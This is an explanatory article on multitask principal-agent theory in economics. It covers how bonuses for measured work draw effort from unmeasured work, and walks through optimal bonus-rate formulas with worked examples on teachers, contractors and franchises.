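# Multitask principal-agent theory: how paying for measured work draws effort from unmeasured work, and whether competing firms can hold back

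## What is the multitask problem?

The multitask problem arises when a job has several duties and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. If the employer pays for the results it can measure, workers have a reason to shift effort to those duties from the rest, and the employer may end up worse off than if it had paid a flat salary. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the problem its standard form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The problem belongs to contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how agreements can work between people whose interests differ.

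In contract theory, a principal wants work done, and an agent does the work and chooses how to divide effort. The usual pair is an employer and an employee, but Holmström's prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), also mentions the client and the lawyer, the patient and the doctor, and the board and the chief executive. In each pair, the agent does not want exactly what the principal wants, and the principal cannot see directly how hard or how well the agent works. The principal does see some result, such as sales booked or units produced.

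A measured task is one whose result the principal can observe well enough to base pay on it. An unmeasured task also matters to the principal, but the principal can't usefully base pay on its result. In Holmström's example, a salesperson's quantity sold is easy to count, but the firm's reputation, which the salesperson builds or damages with every sale, is very hard to measure. Customer feedback helps a little, but unhappy customers complain more often than happy ones give praise, and some important customers never have time to reply.

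The simplest pay formula has a fixed part and a variable part. A salesperson might earn 2,000 dollars a month plus 5 per cent of sales. The 5 per cent is the bonus rate, the extra pay for one more unit of measured performance. Incentives are high-powered when pay depends strongly on measured performance, and low-powered when it depends weakly or not at all. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, used "high-powered" only when the agent keeps all the net revenue that their effort influences, as a small business owner does. His example of low-powered incentives is a cost-plus contract, under which a supplier recovers its costs and earns a margin.

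### The one-task theory and its puzzle

Before 1991 most formal work on incentives assumed a job with a single task. The agent supplies effort *e*, and the principal sees a result *x* = *e* + *ε*, where *ε* stands for luck and measurement error. A bonus on *x* gives the agent a reason to work, but it also makes the agent's income depend on luck. Most people are risk-averse, meaning they would give up some average pay for steadier pay. An employer can usually carry risk more easily than an employee can, so if motivation were no issue, the employer would carry all of it and pay a fixed salary. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), an account of the prize for lay readers, compares this to car insurance. Full cover would protect drivers best but give them less reason to be careful, so insurers make drivers pay part of the damage.

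The trade-off has an exact solution under standard assumptions. Let pay be *αx* + *β*, where *β* is the salary and *α* the bonus rate, and let one unit of output be worth 1 to the principal. The agent works up to the point where one more unit of effort costs exactly *α*. The risk costs the agent the equivalent of ½*rα*²*σ*² in money, where *r* is the agent's aversion to risk and *σ*² the variance of the luck term. In the end the principal pays for this, because the agent will refuse any contract worth less than the best offer elsewhere. The bonus rate that leaves most for the two of them together is

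*α*\* = 1 / (1 + *rσ*²*c*″),

where *c*″ is the speed at which extra effort becomes more costly to the agent. Take a simple case with *c*″ = 1. If *rσ*² is also 1, the best rate is one half. If the measure becomes three times as noisy, the best rate drops to one quarter. An agent who does not mind risk at all (*r* = 0) should get a rate of 1, which amounts to renting the business from the principal for a fixed fee.

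So bonuses should be weaker when agents are more cautious or measures are noisier. But the formula never gives a bonus of zero, because the cost of risk grows with the square of the bonus rate. A very small bonus therefore adds almost nothing to that cost and still draws some effort. The one-task model can give zero if we assume that even the first minute of work is unpleasant, but then an agent on a fixed wage does no work, which is a poor description of salaried staff.

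In a companion result from 1979, Holmström and Steven Shavell independently showed that any additional signal has value in a contract if it carries further information about what the agent did. By that reasoning, employers should be looking for more measures to tie bonuses to. Yet, as Holmström noted in 2016, most employees are on fixed pay and firms use performance pay "rather sparingly".

Noise can't fully explain the gap either. Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that home remodelling contracts seldom include a payment for finishing on time, although delays are frequent and can make a household miserable. Contracts for commercial buildings often do include one, so lawyers evidently know how to draft the clause, and a completion date is easy to verify. A freelance writer may earn a fee per word while a staff reporter at the same publication earns a fixed wage, though their words are equally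 easy to count. Holmström and Milgrom counted the scarcity of such clauses among the "most puzzling and troubling failures" of incentive models.

### Teachers and test scores

They introduced the problem with a controversy of the time over whether American schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters argued, much in line with the one-task theory, that teachers paid this way would work harder and take more interest in how their students do. Opponents expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and to spend less time on how students speak and write, in order to drill the basic skills that standardised tests measure. They preferred a fixed wage to a bonus tied to the part of learning that tests can capture.

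When a job has only one task, opponents of bonuses based on scores are wrong, because scores carry some information about effort and so some bonus must help. Their position becomes coherent once the job has two tasks, and Holmström and Milgrom set out to show when it is also correct. Their new point is that pay influences how agents split their time and care between parts of the job, in addition to motivating work and spreading risk.

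When a school pays a bonus for test scores, a teacher who spends an hour on classroom discussion gives up money that an hour of drill would have earned. The discussion is still as useful to the students and no more tiring to lead. This is an example of effort substitution, in which more effort on one task makes effort on another more costly to the agent, so a reward for the first reduces effort on the second. The school can't pay for good discussions because it has no usable measure of them, but it can lower the bonus on scores so that the teacher gives up less money by holding them. Under some conditions the best bonus is zero, even when the measure of the rewarded task is excellent.

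This argument assumes that a teacher on a flat salary is willing to teach, including the parts that aren't tested. Holmström and Milgrom assume that workers may enjoy their work up to some limit, and that an employer needs incentives only to push them beyond it. This willingness to work at a task without being paid for its result is usually called intrinsic motivation. Without it, the case against test-based pay fails, because teachers on a fixed wage would put effort into neither drill nor discussion.

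The classroom case rests on plausibility. Holmström and Milgrom presented no data on how teachers divide their hours, only a newspaper report about a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating. Her cheating is different from a shift of honest effort from one kind of teaching to another, which is much harder to notice.

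In a factory, a piece rate, meaning a payment for each item made, can lead workers to produce more items of lower quality. If the firm then inspects every item to keep quality from slipping, workers may wear out the machines they share or neglect to maintain them. Even as the firm measures more of the work, workers can still neglect whatever it does not measure.

### Kerr, Williamson and Goodhart

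Managers had long been familiar with the problem. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published a much-reprinted article on organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another, which he updated in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995). He observed that firms hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects. Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications, which are easier to document and count. One of the causes he named was a fascination with "objective" criteria, the simple numbers that managers like to set as standards.

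Kerr advised organisations to find out which behaviour they actually reward, and then to reward the behaviour they want. This helps only when the desired behaviour can be measured, and Holmström and Milgrom were interested in the case where it can't be. Holmström later called Kerr's article "rather thin" on alternative ways to motivate people. In Kerr's own field, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that under certain conditions a sophisticated organisation should reward A and keep hoping for B. In the multitask theory, an organisation can hope for B because workers have some intrinsic motivation to do it, but only if the reward for A is not too strong.

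The other forerunner is Oliver Williamson, who asked why a large firm cannot do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. Suppose a manufacturer buys a supplier and keeps the former owner on as manager, promising him the division's net receipts. He has the same high-powered incentive as before, but he no longer owns the machines. Williamson expected such a manager to run the equipment hard, put off maintenance and leave the damage to a successor. The manager is also at risk, because the new owner controls the accounts and can understate the receipts. When both sides foresee these problems, they settle on a salary. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), describes strong, or high-powered, incentives as a defining feature of markets and weak ones as a defining feature of firms.

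Fast-food chains show the contrast. Holmström and Milgrom cited studies of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, where a franchisee who owned a restaurant paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while the manager of a near-identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Holmström and Milgrom's model explains the difference by treating upkeep of the asset as the unmeasured task. It does not need the assumption, central to Williamson's work, that the parties have made investments useful only to each other.

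The multitask problem is distinct from Goodhart's law in its narrow sense, though readers new to the problem often confuse the two. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. It comes from a remark about monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart made at a conference in Sydney in 1975, that statistical relationships seemed to break down worst for the monetary quantities the authorities had chosen as targets. Goodhart (2018) described the remark as a humorous, throwaway line. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name more broadly, to cases where people rely on a metric until further optimisation is useless or harmful, which includes some multitask cases. The narrow sense fits the American bank Wells Fargo, where staff under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts that customers had not asked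 for, and the number of accounts stopped tracking real business. In the multitask case, the measure can stay perfectly accurate. Test scores may still record exactly how well children do arithmetic, and the arithmetic may truly improve, while their essays get worse because the teacher spends less time on writing. A better arithmetic test would not restore that time, and it could even do harm, because an employer who followed the one-task formula would respond to a less noisy measure by raising the bonus.

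The multitask advice is to keep incentives weak where important work goes unmeasured. The basic model behind this advice has a single principal and represents the rest of the labour market only by the value of the best offer the agent could get elsewhere. Real employers have rivals who set their own bonuses. Kerr noticed a small example in universities. A record of publications impresses other universities, while a reputation for good teaching does not transfer well, so a professor has reason to favour research even if the present employer would prefer otherwise. Similarly, a firm that cuts its bonuses may lose the people who are best at the measured part of the job to a competitor that pays for it. It may also lose customers who can compare firms only on the measured result. Can a firm keep its incentives weak when its rivals do not?

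## How does paying for one task draw effort away from another?

What a firm loses by matching a rival's bonuses depends on the bonus it would otherwise have chosen. The 1991 model gives a formula for that bonus, which depends largely on whether work on the measured task makes work on the unmeasured task harder or easier for the agent.

### The linear model

The agent now chooses a list of efforts *t* = (*t*₁, *t*₂, …), one for each task, instead of a single effort *e*. These efforts bring the principal a benefit *B*(*t*) and cost the agent *C*(*t*), which is the money value of the agent's time, fatigue and boredom. Each further unit of effort costs the agent more than the last.

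The principal does not see the agent's efforts and may never see the benefit either. A school, for example, cannot observe everything its pupils gain from a year of lessons. The principal sees signals instead. In the simplest version, each signal is effort plus noise, *x*₁ = *t*₁ + *ε*₁, where the noise is normally distributed with variance *σ*². The variance is higher for tasks that are harder to measure, and Holmström and Milgrom let it go to infinity for a task without any usable measure.

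Pay is linear, as in the one-task model. If task 1 is the only measured task, the agent earns a salary *β* plus *α* for each unit of *x*₁. The agent has a constant aversion to risk *r*, which means that wealth makes no difference to how much the agent dislikes a given gamble. The job is then worth as much to the agent as a certain payment of

*αt*₁ + *β* − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − ½*rα*²*σ*².

The last term is the cost of risk from the one-task model, called the risk premium. The principal does not mind risk and expects to keep

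*B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − *αt*₁ − *β*.

When the two are added, the pay cancels out. What remains is the joint surplus:

*S* = *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − ½*rα*²*σ*².

The salary *β* has dropped out because it only divides the surplus between the principal and the agent. They may haggle over the salary, but they want the same bonus rate. If a rival makes the agent a better offer, the principal in this model therefore raises the salary and leaves the bonus rate alone. Competition can push bonuses up only if something else is added to the model.

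### How the agent divides effort

The agent adds effort to a task for as long as the extra pay is greater than the extra cost. Let *C*₁ be the cost to the agent of one more unit of work on task 1, and *C*₂ the same for task 2. If the agent puts some effort into both tasks, the agent's rule is

*C*₁ = *α* and *C*₂ = 0.

The agent chooses effort on the measured task by the same rule as in the one-task model. On the unmeasured task, more work brings no more pay, so the agent works only as much as intrinsic motivation supports and stops where the work would start to be a burden. One-task models usually leave out this unpaid effort. Holmström and Milgrom point out that the omission is harmless there, because the amount of unpaid effort does not affect the best contract.

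Now suppose the principal raises *α*. Effort on task 1 rises, and the effect on task 2 depends on *C*₁₂, the amount by which one more unit of work on task 1 raises the cost of the next unit of work on task 2. If drilling pupils for a test tires a teacher and so makes class discussion harder for her, *C*₁₂ is positive. The last few minutes of discussion were no burden before, but they become one after more drill, so she shortens the discussion until its last minute is no burden again. Each extra unit of drill removes *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units of discussion, where *C*₂₂ is the rate at which discussion becomes more tiring as she does more of it.

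Tasks with a positive *C*₁₂ are substitutes. If *C*₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and more work on task 1 leads the agent to do more of task 2. If *C*₁₂ is zero, a bonus on task 1 does not change effort on task 2.

### The best bonus rate

The principal chooses *α* knowing how the agent will react. One extra unit of effort on task 1 brings a benefit of *B*₁ and costs the agent *α*, because the agent is already working at the point where *C*₁ = *α*. It also displaces *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units of effort on task 2, each worth *B*₂ to the principal. Dropping those units saves the agent nothing, because their marginal cost was zero. The net gain from the extra unit is therefore *B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ − *α*.

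A slightly higher rate brings 1/(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂) extra units of task 1 for each unit of increase in *α*, and it raises the risk premium by *rσ*²*α*. The best rate is the one at which the gain and the added risk balance:

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²·(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

The numerator is the value of a unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator is the same as in the one-task formula, except that *C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂ replaces *c*″. This term is smaller than *C*₁₁ alone because an agent who can readjust task 2 responds more strongly to a bonus on task 1. Since *C*₁₂ is squared in the denominator, its sign matters only in the numerator, where a positive *C*₁₂ lowers the rate and a negative one raises it. When *C*₁₂ is zero, the formula reduces to the one-task rate.

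Interactions in the principal's benefit, *B*, do not appear in the formula. A common defence of test-based pay relies on such an interaction. It holds that basic skills are the foundation of higher ones, so rewarding teachers for teaching the basics can't do much harm. This can raise the value placed on basic skills, *B*₁, but it does not stop a tired teacher from cutting the discussion, because nobody pays her according to *B*. To show that the bonus also helps the unmeasured part of teaching, a defender would have to show that drill makes the rest of the job easier *for the teacher*.

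The problem remains even when the agent does not mind risk. With *r* at zero, the formula gives *B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, which is still below *B*₁ when the tasks are substitutes. In the one-task theory, the principal could solve the problem by renting the business to such an agent, but here the principal can hand over only the measurable returns, and an agent who owned those would neglect the rest.

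The formula holds only if the agent puts some effort into both tasks. Otherwise it can give a rate that makes no sense, so anyone using it needs to check that both resulting efforts are positive.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent's cost and the principal's benefit are

*C* = ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − 0.4*t*₂ and *B* = *t*₁ + *t*₂,

with *rσ*² = 0.25. The squared terms make each task more tiring the more the agent does of it. The term ½*t*₁*t*₂ makes the tasks compete, so *C*₁₂ is ½, while *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are both 1. The last term is intrinsic motivation. The agent enjoys the first units of task 2, and would do 0.4 units of it unpaid if there were nothing else to do.

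An analyst who overlooks task 2 would use the one-task formula and recommend a rate of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The agent's rule then gives *t*₁ + ½*t*₂ = 0.8 and *t*₂ + ½*t*₁ − 0.4 = 0, so *t*₁ = 0.8 and *t*₂ = 0. Doing this much measured work leaves the agent unwilling to do any unmeasured work.

The multitask formula gives (1 − ½) / (1 + 0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.42. The figures below are rounded.

| Bonus rate | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Benefit | Agent's cost | Risk premium | Joint surplus |
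|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The analyst's bonus doubles the benefit, from 0.40 to 0.80, but leaves the two sides worse off than a flat salary would. The analyst now does a lot of tiring work at an uncertain wage instead of a little pleasant work, and the employer has to compensate for that in pay. An employer who looked only at output would probably consider the scheme a success.

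With these numbers, setting the bonus too high is much worse than setting it too low. Paying no bonus loses about 0.03 compared with the best rate, while the one-task rate loses about 0.11. Any rate above roughly 0.63 does worse than no bonus.

Very small bonuses are useless here too. On a flat salary the agent already does 0.4 units of task 2, so even the first unit of task 1 costs the agent 0.2, and a bonus below that draws no effort and only adds risk. In the one-task model, where the first minutes of work were costless, a small bonus was always worth paying. Holmström and Milgrom describe such a threshold as a fixed cost of providing incentives for an activity, and note that its size can depend on what else the agent does.

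If task 2 is worth twice as much to the principal, so that *B* = *t*₁ + 2*t*₂, the numerator becomes 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, and the best bonus is zero. The flat salary now yields a surplus of 0.88. The one-task rate still yields 0.40, because under it the agent does none of task 2. A flat salary can also be best for more general reasons that don't depend on the numbers cancelling as they do here.

Better measurement of task 1 would not help much. In the original example, where both tasks are equally valuable, removing all the noise from the measure of task 1 would raise the best rate from 0.42 to only 0.5, and the surplus from 0.51 to only 0.54. A principal who could see both efforts and order the best mix would get a surplus of 1.04. Most of the loss therefore comes from having no way to reward task 2.

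Suppose instead that the employer finds a poor measure of task 2, with four times the variance of the measure of task 1. The general formula, which sets all the rates together, gives a rate of about 0.46 on task 2 and raises the rate on task 1 to about 0.62. The surplus rises to about 0.73. In this example, a poor measure of the neglected task is worth far more than a perfect measure of task 1. It also lets the employer pay a stronger bonus on task 1, because the agent now has a reason not to abandon task 2.

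Holmström similarly argued in his prize lecture that an employer can encourage a badly measured task by paying for it on whatever measure exists, or by paying less for the task that competes with it. When only the competing task is perfectly measured, he explained, it is always worth paying somewhat less for it than the rate that would be best for that task alone. A tiny cut from that rate loses almost nothing on the perfectly measured task, because the gains and losses from a small change balance there, but it brings a definite gain on the other task.

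### When the tasks help each other

The case for weaker bonuses reverses if the tasks are complements. A programmer who gets a bonus for every bug she fixes may need little extra effort to write a note explaining the fault to her colleagues once she has traced it. Paying her for fixes then leads to more notes as well.

Changing the sign of the interaction term in the example shows the size of the effect. The cost then contains −½*t*₁*t*₂, and *C*₁₂ is −½. The one-task analysis still gives a bonus rate of 0.8, but the multitask formula now gives 1.5/1.1875, or about 1.26. The principal should pay more for a unit of measured work than it is worth, because each unit also leads the agent to do half a unit of unmeasured work for no bonus. The surplus is about 2.17 at this rate, compared with 2.00 at the one-task rate and 0.91 with no bonus.

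Whether bonuses should be weak when some of the work is unmeasured therefore depends on *C*₁₂, and an employer can't work out its value for a particular job from theory alone. For most of their paper, Holmström and Milgrom assume that the agent's cost depends only on the total effort across all tasks, as if the agent had a single stock of attention to share out. An hour spent on one task then always raises the agent's cost of an hour on another. This assumption is reasonable for jobs in which time is the scarce resource, but it rules out complements, and several of their best-known results come from this special case.

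### Why the model uses linear pay

Real contracts often contain targets, thresholds and caps, but the model allows only a salary plus a constant rate. This linear pay is convenient, and assuming it also avoids the absurd answer that follows from the simple model with normal noise if the principal can choose any pay scheme.

James Mirrlees found the problem in the 1970s. When noise is normally distributed, a terrible result is vastly more likely from an agent who slacked than from one who worked. The principal can therefore pay a fixed wage and impose a severe penalty if the result falls below some very low cutoff. By lowering the cutoff and making the penalty harsher, the principal can keep the agent working while almost never having to punish an agent who works. If there is no limit to how badly off the penalty can make the agent, such schemes can come arbitrarily close to the outcome with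 perfect information but never reach it, so no best contract exists. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, but it comes from a very natural model. More generally, the survey *Incentives Between Firms and Within* recounts that the best contract in the classic model is extremely sensitive to the details of the agent's tastes and of the noise, and is linear only under very special assumptions.

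In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmström and Milgrom (1987) avoided this problem by letting the agent adjust effort over time. In Mirrlees's model, the agent chooses effort once and then waits for the result, but real agents see how things are going and adjust. For example, a salesperson who earns a lump-sum bonus for reaching a monthly target may hold back sales to get a head start on the next month if she has already reached the target, or if she is far short of it near the end of the month. With a constant commission, one more sale earns her the same amount on any day, whatever she has sold so far.

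In the simplest form of their argument, the salesperson sells one unit or none in each short period, and chooses her effort each time after seeing all her results to date. Because each period has only two possible results, any pay scheme for it is a base payment plus a bonus for a sale. Her dislike of risk doesn't change as she gets richer, and her effort has the same money cost every period, so past luck has no bearing on how she should be paid next. The best contract therefore repeats the same bonus every period, and over the month she earns a base amount plus a constant sum per sale.

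As the periods get shorter, this becomes a continuous-time model. The agent controls the average speed at which results build up, while small random shocks push them up and down. The best contract is linear in the final total, and the agent keeps effort constant throughout. The solution is the same as in a model where the agent chooses effort only once and the principal may use only linear pay. The 1991 model has both of these unrealistic restrictions, which Holmström and Milgrom describe as "exactly offsetting". The 1987 result also holds when there are several tasks, each with its own pay rate, and when the principal sees only totals such as revenue or profit.

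The justification does not cover all the later uses of the model. Holmström and Milgrom considered the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in jobs where profits build up through persistent effort. Piece rates and commissions fit this description. They admitted that they also applied the model to other settings because it was so easy to work with.

*Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision* (Hellwig and Schmidt, 2001) examines the assumptions behind the proof. Besides constant risk aversion, the proof requires a job that stays the same from one period to the next, which excludes a worker who learns or a product that goes out of fashion. In the continuous version, the agent can change the average result but not its variability, so the model doesn't cover a fund manager who can take bigger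 gambles with clients' money.

They also found that pay can be linear in the number of times each outcome occurs without being linear in total sales. Suppose that a salesperson can sell none, one or two units in a day. Under the basic 1987 argument, she should earn a fixed amount for each kind of day, but a two-sale day need not earn twice as much as a one-sale day. Justifying pay that is linear in sales or profits, which is what employers actually use, requires that the principal see less. Hellwig and Schmidt showed that such pay is approximately best when periods are short, the principal sees only the total at the end, and the agent can destroy some of the profits unnoticed.

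Linear pay can also be derived from other assumptions. In *Tractability in Incentive Contracting* (2011), Edmans and Gabaix derived linear contracts without requiring constant risk aversion, normal noise or continuous time, provided that effort has a monetary cost. Their model focuses mainly on how to induce a given level of effort, and less on which level the principal should want.

The direction of effort substitution does not depend on pay being linear, though the exact rate, such as the 0.42 in the example, does. As long as nobody pays for task 2, the agent works on it until *C*₂ = 0, whatever the shape of the pay for task 1. A target, a prize or a threat of dismissal that draws more effort into task 1 will therefore reduce effort on task 2 if the two tasks are substitutes.

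### Contracts for an employer who knows little

Holmström and Milgrom suggested in their 1987 paper that linear contracts are popular because they are robust, but they were not satisfied with how well their model supported this explanation. Carroll addressed it directly in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015). In his model, the principal knows only some of the actions the agent could take and has no idea how likely the others are. The principal judges each contract by the worst outcome it could produce. Neither side minds risk, and pay can never fall below zero.

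Suppose a contract gives the agent a third of output, and the principal knows of one action that would leave the agent with 400 after costs. The agent will choose another action only if it leaves at least as much. The agent's pay is therefore at least 400, and the principal, who keeps twice that pay, gets at least 800. Carroll proved that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one. Under a curved contract, some unknown action could pay the agent well and the principal badly.

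Later work has mostly supported this result. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a variant by Dütting and colleagues in which the principal knows each action's cost and average result but not how the results vary. Linear contracts again give the best guarantee in this variant. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) finds that linear contracts remain best even when the principal can experiment over any finite number of periods.

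*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a principal who draws the contract at random can get a better guarantee than any single contract gives, and that the improvement can be arbitrarily large. Every contract in the draw can still be linear, so the agent always sees a linear offer. The paper also lists related models in which the best robust contract is not linear.

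None of this supports the rates that the 1991 formula recommends. Suppose the principal knows of one productive action, which costs the agent 100 and yields 400 on average, and knows that the agent could also do nothing. If these are the only possibilities, a share of one quarter is enough to get the agent to work, and the principal keeps 300. If there may be others, Carroll's formula gives the agent a share of one half, which guarantees the principal 100. A share of one quarter would guarantee the principal nothing, since the agent would be just as happy with any costless action that produced no output. Carroll warned against using his theorem to defend models that assume full knowledge of the job and then consider only linear pay, and the 1991 model is one of them.

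A more basic difficulty in applying Carroll's model to jobs with unmeasured tasks is that it assumes the principal observes the output it cares about. Paying the agent a share of that output then aligns the agent's interests with the principal's. His extension to several measures still includes output as one of them. A school can base teachers' pay on test scores, but not on everything pupils will gain from their lessons.

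## When is it best to pay no bonus at all?

The formula for the best bonus rate gives zero only when the measured work happens to be worth as much as the unmeasured work it displaces. Proposition 1 of the 1991 paper shows that a zero bonus is best for a whole class of jobs, even when the two values differ. Holmström and Milgrom illustrated it with home remodelling, where contracts rarely include a payment for finishing on time.

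### The home contractor

A contractor divides each day between *t*₁ hours of keeping the work on schedule and *t*₂ hours of care, meaning attention to detail, courtesy and helpful advice. The homeowner can measure punctuality, at least roughly, but has no usable measure of care.

The contractor's cost *C* depends only on his total hours, so an hour of care is as tiring as an hour spent on the schedule. He is willing to work up to a total of *t̄* hours without extra pay. If he takes no care, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner, however promptly he finishes it. In symbols, *B*(*t*₁, 0) = 0.

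Under these assumptions, the best linear contract is a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. The proof compares a zero bonus with positive and negative bonuses.

With no bonus, the contractor's pay does not depend on how he spends his day. He works *t̄* hours, does not mind how he divides them, and so follows the homeowner's instructions. The homeowner asks for the division that maximizes *B*. The contractor bears no risk, and the surplus is this maximum minus *C*(*t̄*).

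With any positive bonus, the contractor can earn more for the same total effort by moving an hour from care to the schedule. This is true of every hour he spends on care, so he stops taking care altogether and *B* falls to zero. That leaves only his cost and the risk premium, which are both subtracted from the surplus. His cost is lowest when his total effort is *t̄*, so the surplus is at most −*C*(*t̄*), which is less than the fixed price achieves.

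A negative bonus cuts the contractor's pay for being punctual. He then spends no time on the schedule and at most *t̄* hours on care. The homeowner could have asked him to spend all his working time on care under the fixed price, without making his pay uncertain, so the homeowner gains nothing from the deduction.

Suppose the contractor is content to work eight hours a day, and *h* hours beyond that cost him 5*h*² dollars. If he spends *t*₁ hours on the schedule and *t*₂ hours on care, the day's work is worth 100√(*t*₂(*t*₁ + 2)) dollars to the homeowner. Under a fixed price, she asks for five hours of care and three on the schedule, and the day's work is worth 500 dollars. If she instead offers 10 dollars for each hour's progress on the schedule, he works nine hours, spends them all on the schedule, and produces nothing of value. A bonus of one cent would do almost as much damage. If she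 deducts pay for punctuality, he spends all eight hours on care, and the day's work is worth 400 dollars.

The contractor's attitude to risk does not change this ranking. Risk aversion only adds a risk premium, which makes any bonus slightly worse, and the fixed price is best even without that premium. For the same reason, a perfect measure of punctuality would not make a bonus worthwhile.

An agent will split his time between two equally tiring tasks only if both pay the same per hour. Otherwise he would move his hours to the one that pays better. The homeowner can't pay extra for an hour of care, so to get both she must pay nothing extra for an hour spent keeping to the schedule.

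Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain the punctuality clauses in commercial construction. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can specify and check quality, which makes a bonus for speed less risky. They also observed that manufacturers who pay piece rates often monitor quality carefully, and they warned against rewarding individual projects when the same people owe effort to a team and nobody can tell who contributed what.

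### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes an agent who will do some work without a bonus. If the contractor disliked every hour of work, a fixed price would get no work from him, and a bonus would get only punctuality, which is worthless on its own. Zero would still be the best bonus, but only because no contract would be worth signing. If the unmeasured task were useful but not essential, such an agent should get the full one-task bonus, because it can't draw him away from unmeasured work he wouldn't do anyway.

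The agent must also be indifferent about how he divides his time. Suppose the contractor prefers working on the schedule to talking with the homeowner by the equivalent of 10 cents an hour. Under a fixed price, he spends the whole day on the schedule and the job is worthless. If he instead prefers care by 10 cents an hour, he spends the whole day on care, and the day is worth 400 dollars instead of 500. In either case, the homeowner could make him indifferent with a deduction or bonus of exactly 10 cents an hour, but she would have to know his tastes to the cent. Even an indifferent contractor must be willing to divide his time as she asks, and his pay gives him no reason to.

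The best bonus is exactly zero only if the tasks are perfect substitutes, but it stays far below the value of the work as long as they compete closely. Suppose the contractor likes to spend five hours a day on care, which is also what the homeowner wants. Straying from this by an hour costs him 50 cents, and straying by two hours costs four times as much. A small bonus now shifts only a little of his time, so the homeowner should pay one. Leaving risk aside, the best bonus is about 22 cents for an hour's progress that is worth roughly 50 dollars to her, and it raises the surplus by about half a dollar a day. If straying by an hour costs him 5 dollars, the best bonus rises to about 8 dollars. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledged something similar in a footnote to a related result about employees. With a more general cost function, an employee's commission need not be zero, though it is always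 smaller than an independent contractor's.

If a job done without care still has some value, the homeowner can either pay a fixed price and get a balanced day, or pay a strong bonus and get a long day spent entirely on the schedule. Suppose that each hour on the schedule is worth 40 dollars and *t*₂ hours of care add 100√*t*₂ dollars. The fixed price then yields a surplus of about 383 dollars. A bonus of 40 dollars makes the contractor work twelve hours without any care, and the surplus is 400 dollars after deducting for his extra fatigue, provided he does not mind risk. The strong bonus is therefore better, although any bonus below about 21 dollars is worse than none. If an hour on the schedule is worth only 30 dollars, the fixed price is better, with a surplus of about 323 dollars compared with 285 for the strong bonus.

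The case for a flat wage is therefore strongest where neglecting the unmeasured task would ruin everything else. MIT Sloan reported that Holmström's Nobel lecture mentioned the Gulf oil spill as one such case, where excessive rewards for output may have led to compromises on safety.

A zero bonus can also be best when tasks compete only partly. Suppose that an extra hour of test drill displaces half an hour of class discussion, and that an hour of discussion is worth more than twice as much as an hour of drill. The optimal-rate formula then gives a negative rate, so in theory the school should charge teachers for good scores. But Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that such a charge is useless if teachers can lower their pupils' scores without effort, for instance by telling them to leave questions blank. The best feasible bonus is then zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.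 This result is more robust than Proposition 1 because it holds over a range of values and does not require the teacher to be indifferent between the tasks.

### Why a small bonus can cost more than it brings

A bonus draws no measured work until it covers the agent's cost of the first unit, *k*. A bonus of *k* already creates a risk premium of ½*rk*²*σ*², a fixed cost that the principal has to pay before getting anything in return.

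The optimal-rate formula leaves out this fixed cost. Take the earlier numerical example with competing tasks, but let a unit of the unmeasured task be worth 1.4 times a unit of the measured one. The formula gives a bonus rate of about 0.25, and at that rate the agent puts some effort into both tasks, so the formula appears to apply. Yet the surplus is 0.637, which is lower than the 0.640 under a flat salary. The bonus draws no measured work until it exceeds 0.2, and at 0.25 it draws too little to make up for the risk. An employer using the formula should therefore also check whether the surplus would be higher with no bonus.

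In Proposition 1, the fixed cost of paying any bonus is much larger and does not come from risk. If the homeowner offers even a one-cent bonus, she loses all the care she was getting without one.

### Baker's account: distorted measures

In papers from 1992 and 2002, the economist George Baker explained weak bonuses by distortion in the performance measure. A measure is distorted when the agent's actions affect it in different proportions from the principal's true benefit. A bonus based on such a measure encourages the wrong mix of actions, even if the measure contains no noise and the actions do not compete for the agent's time.

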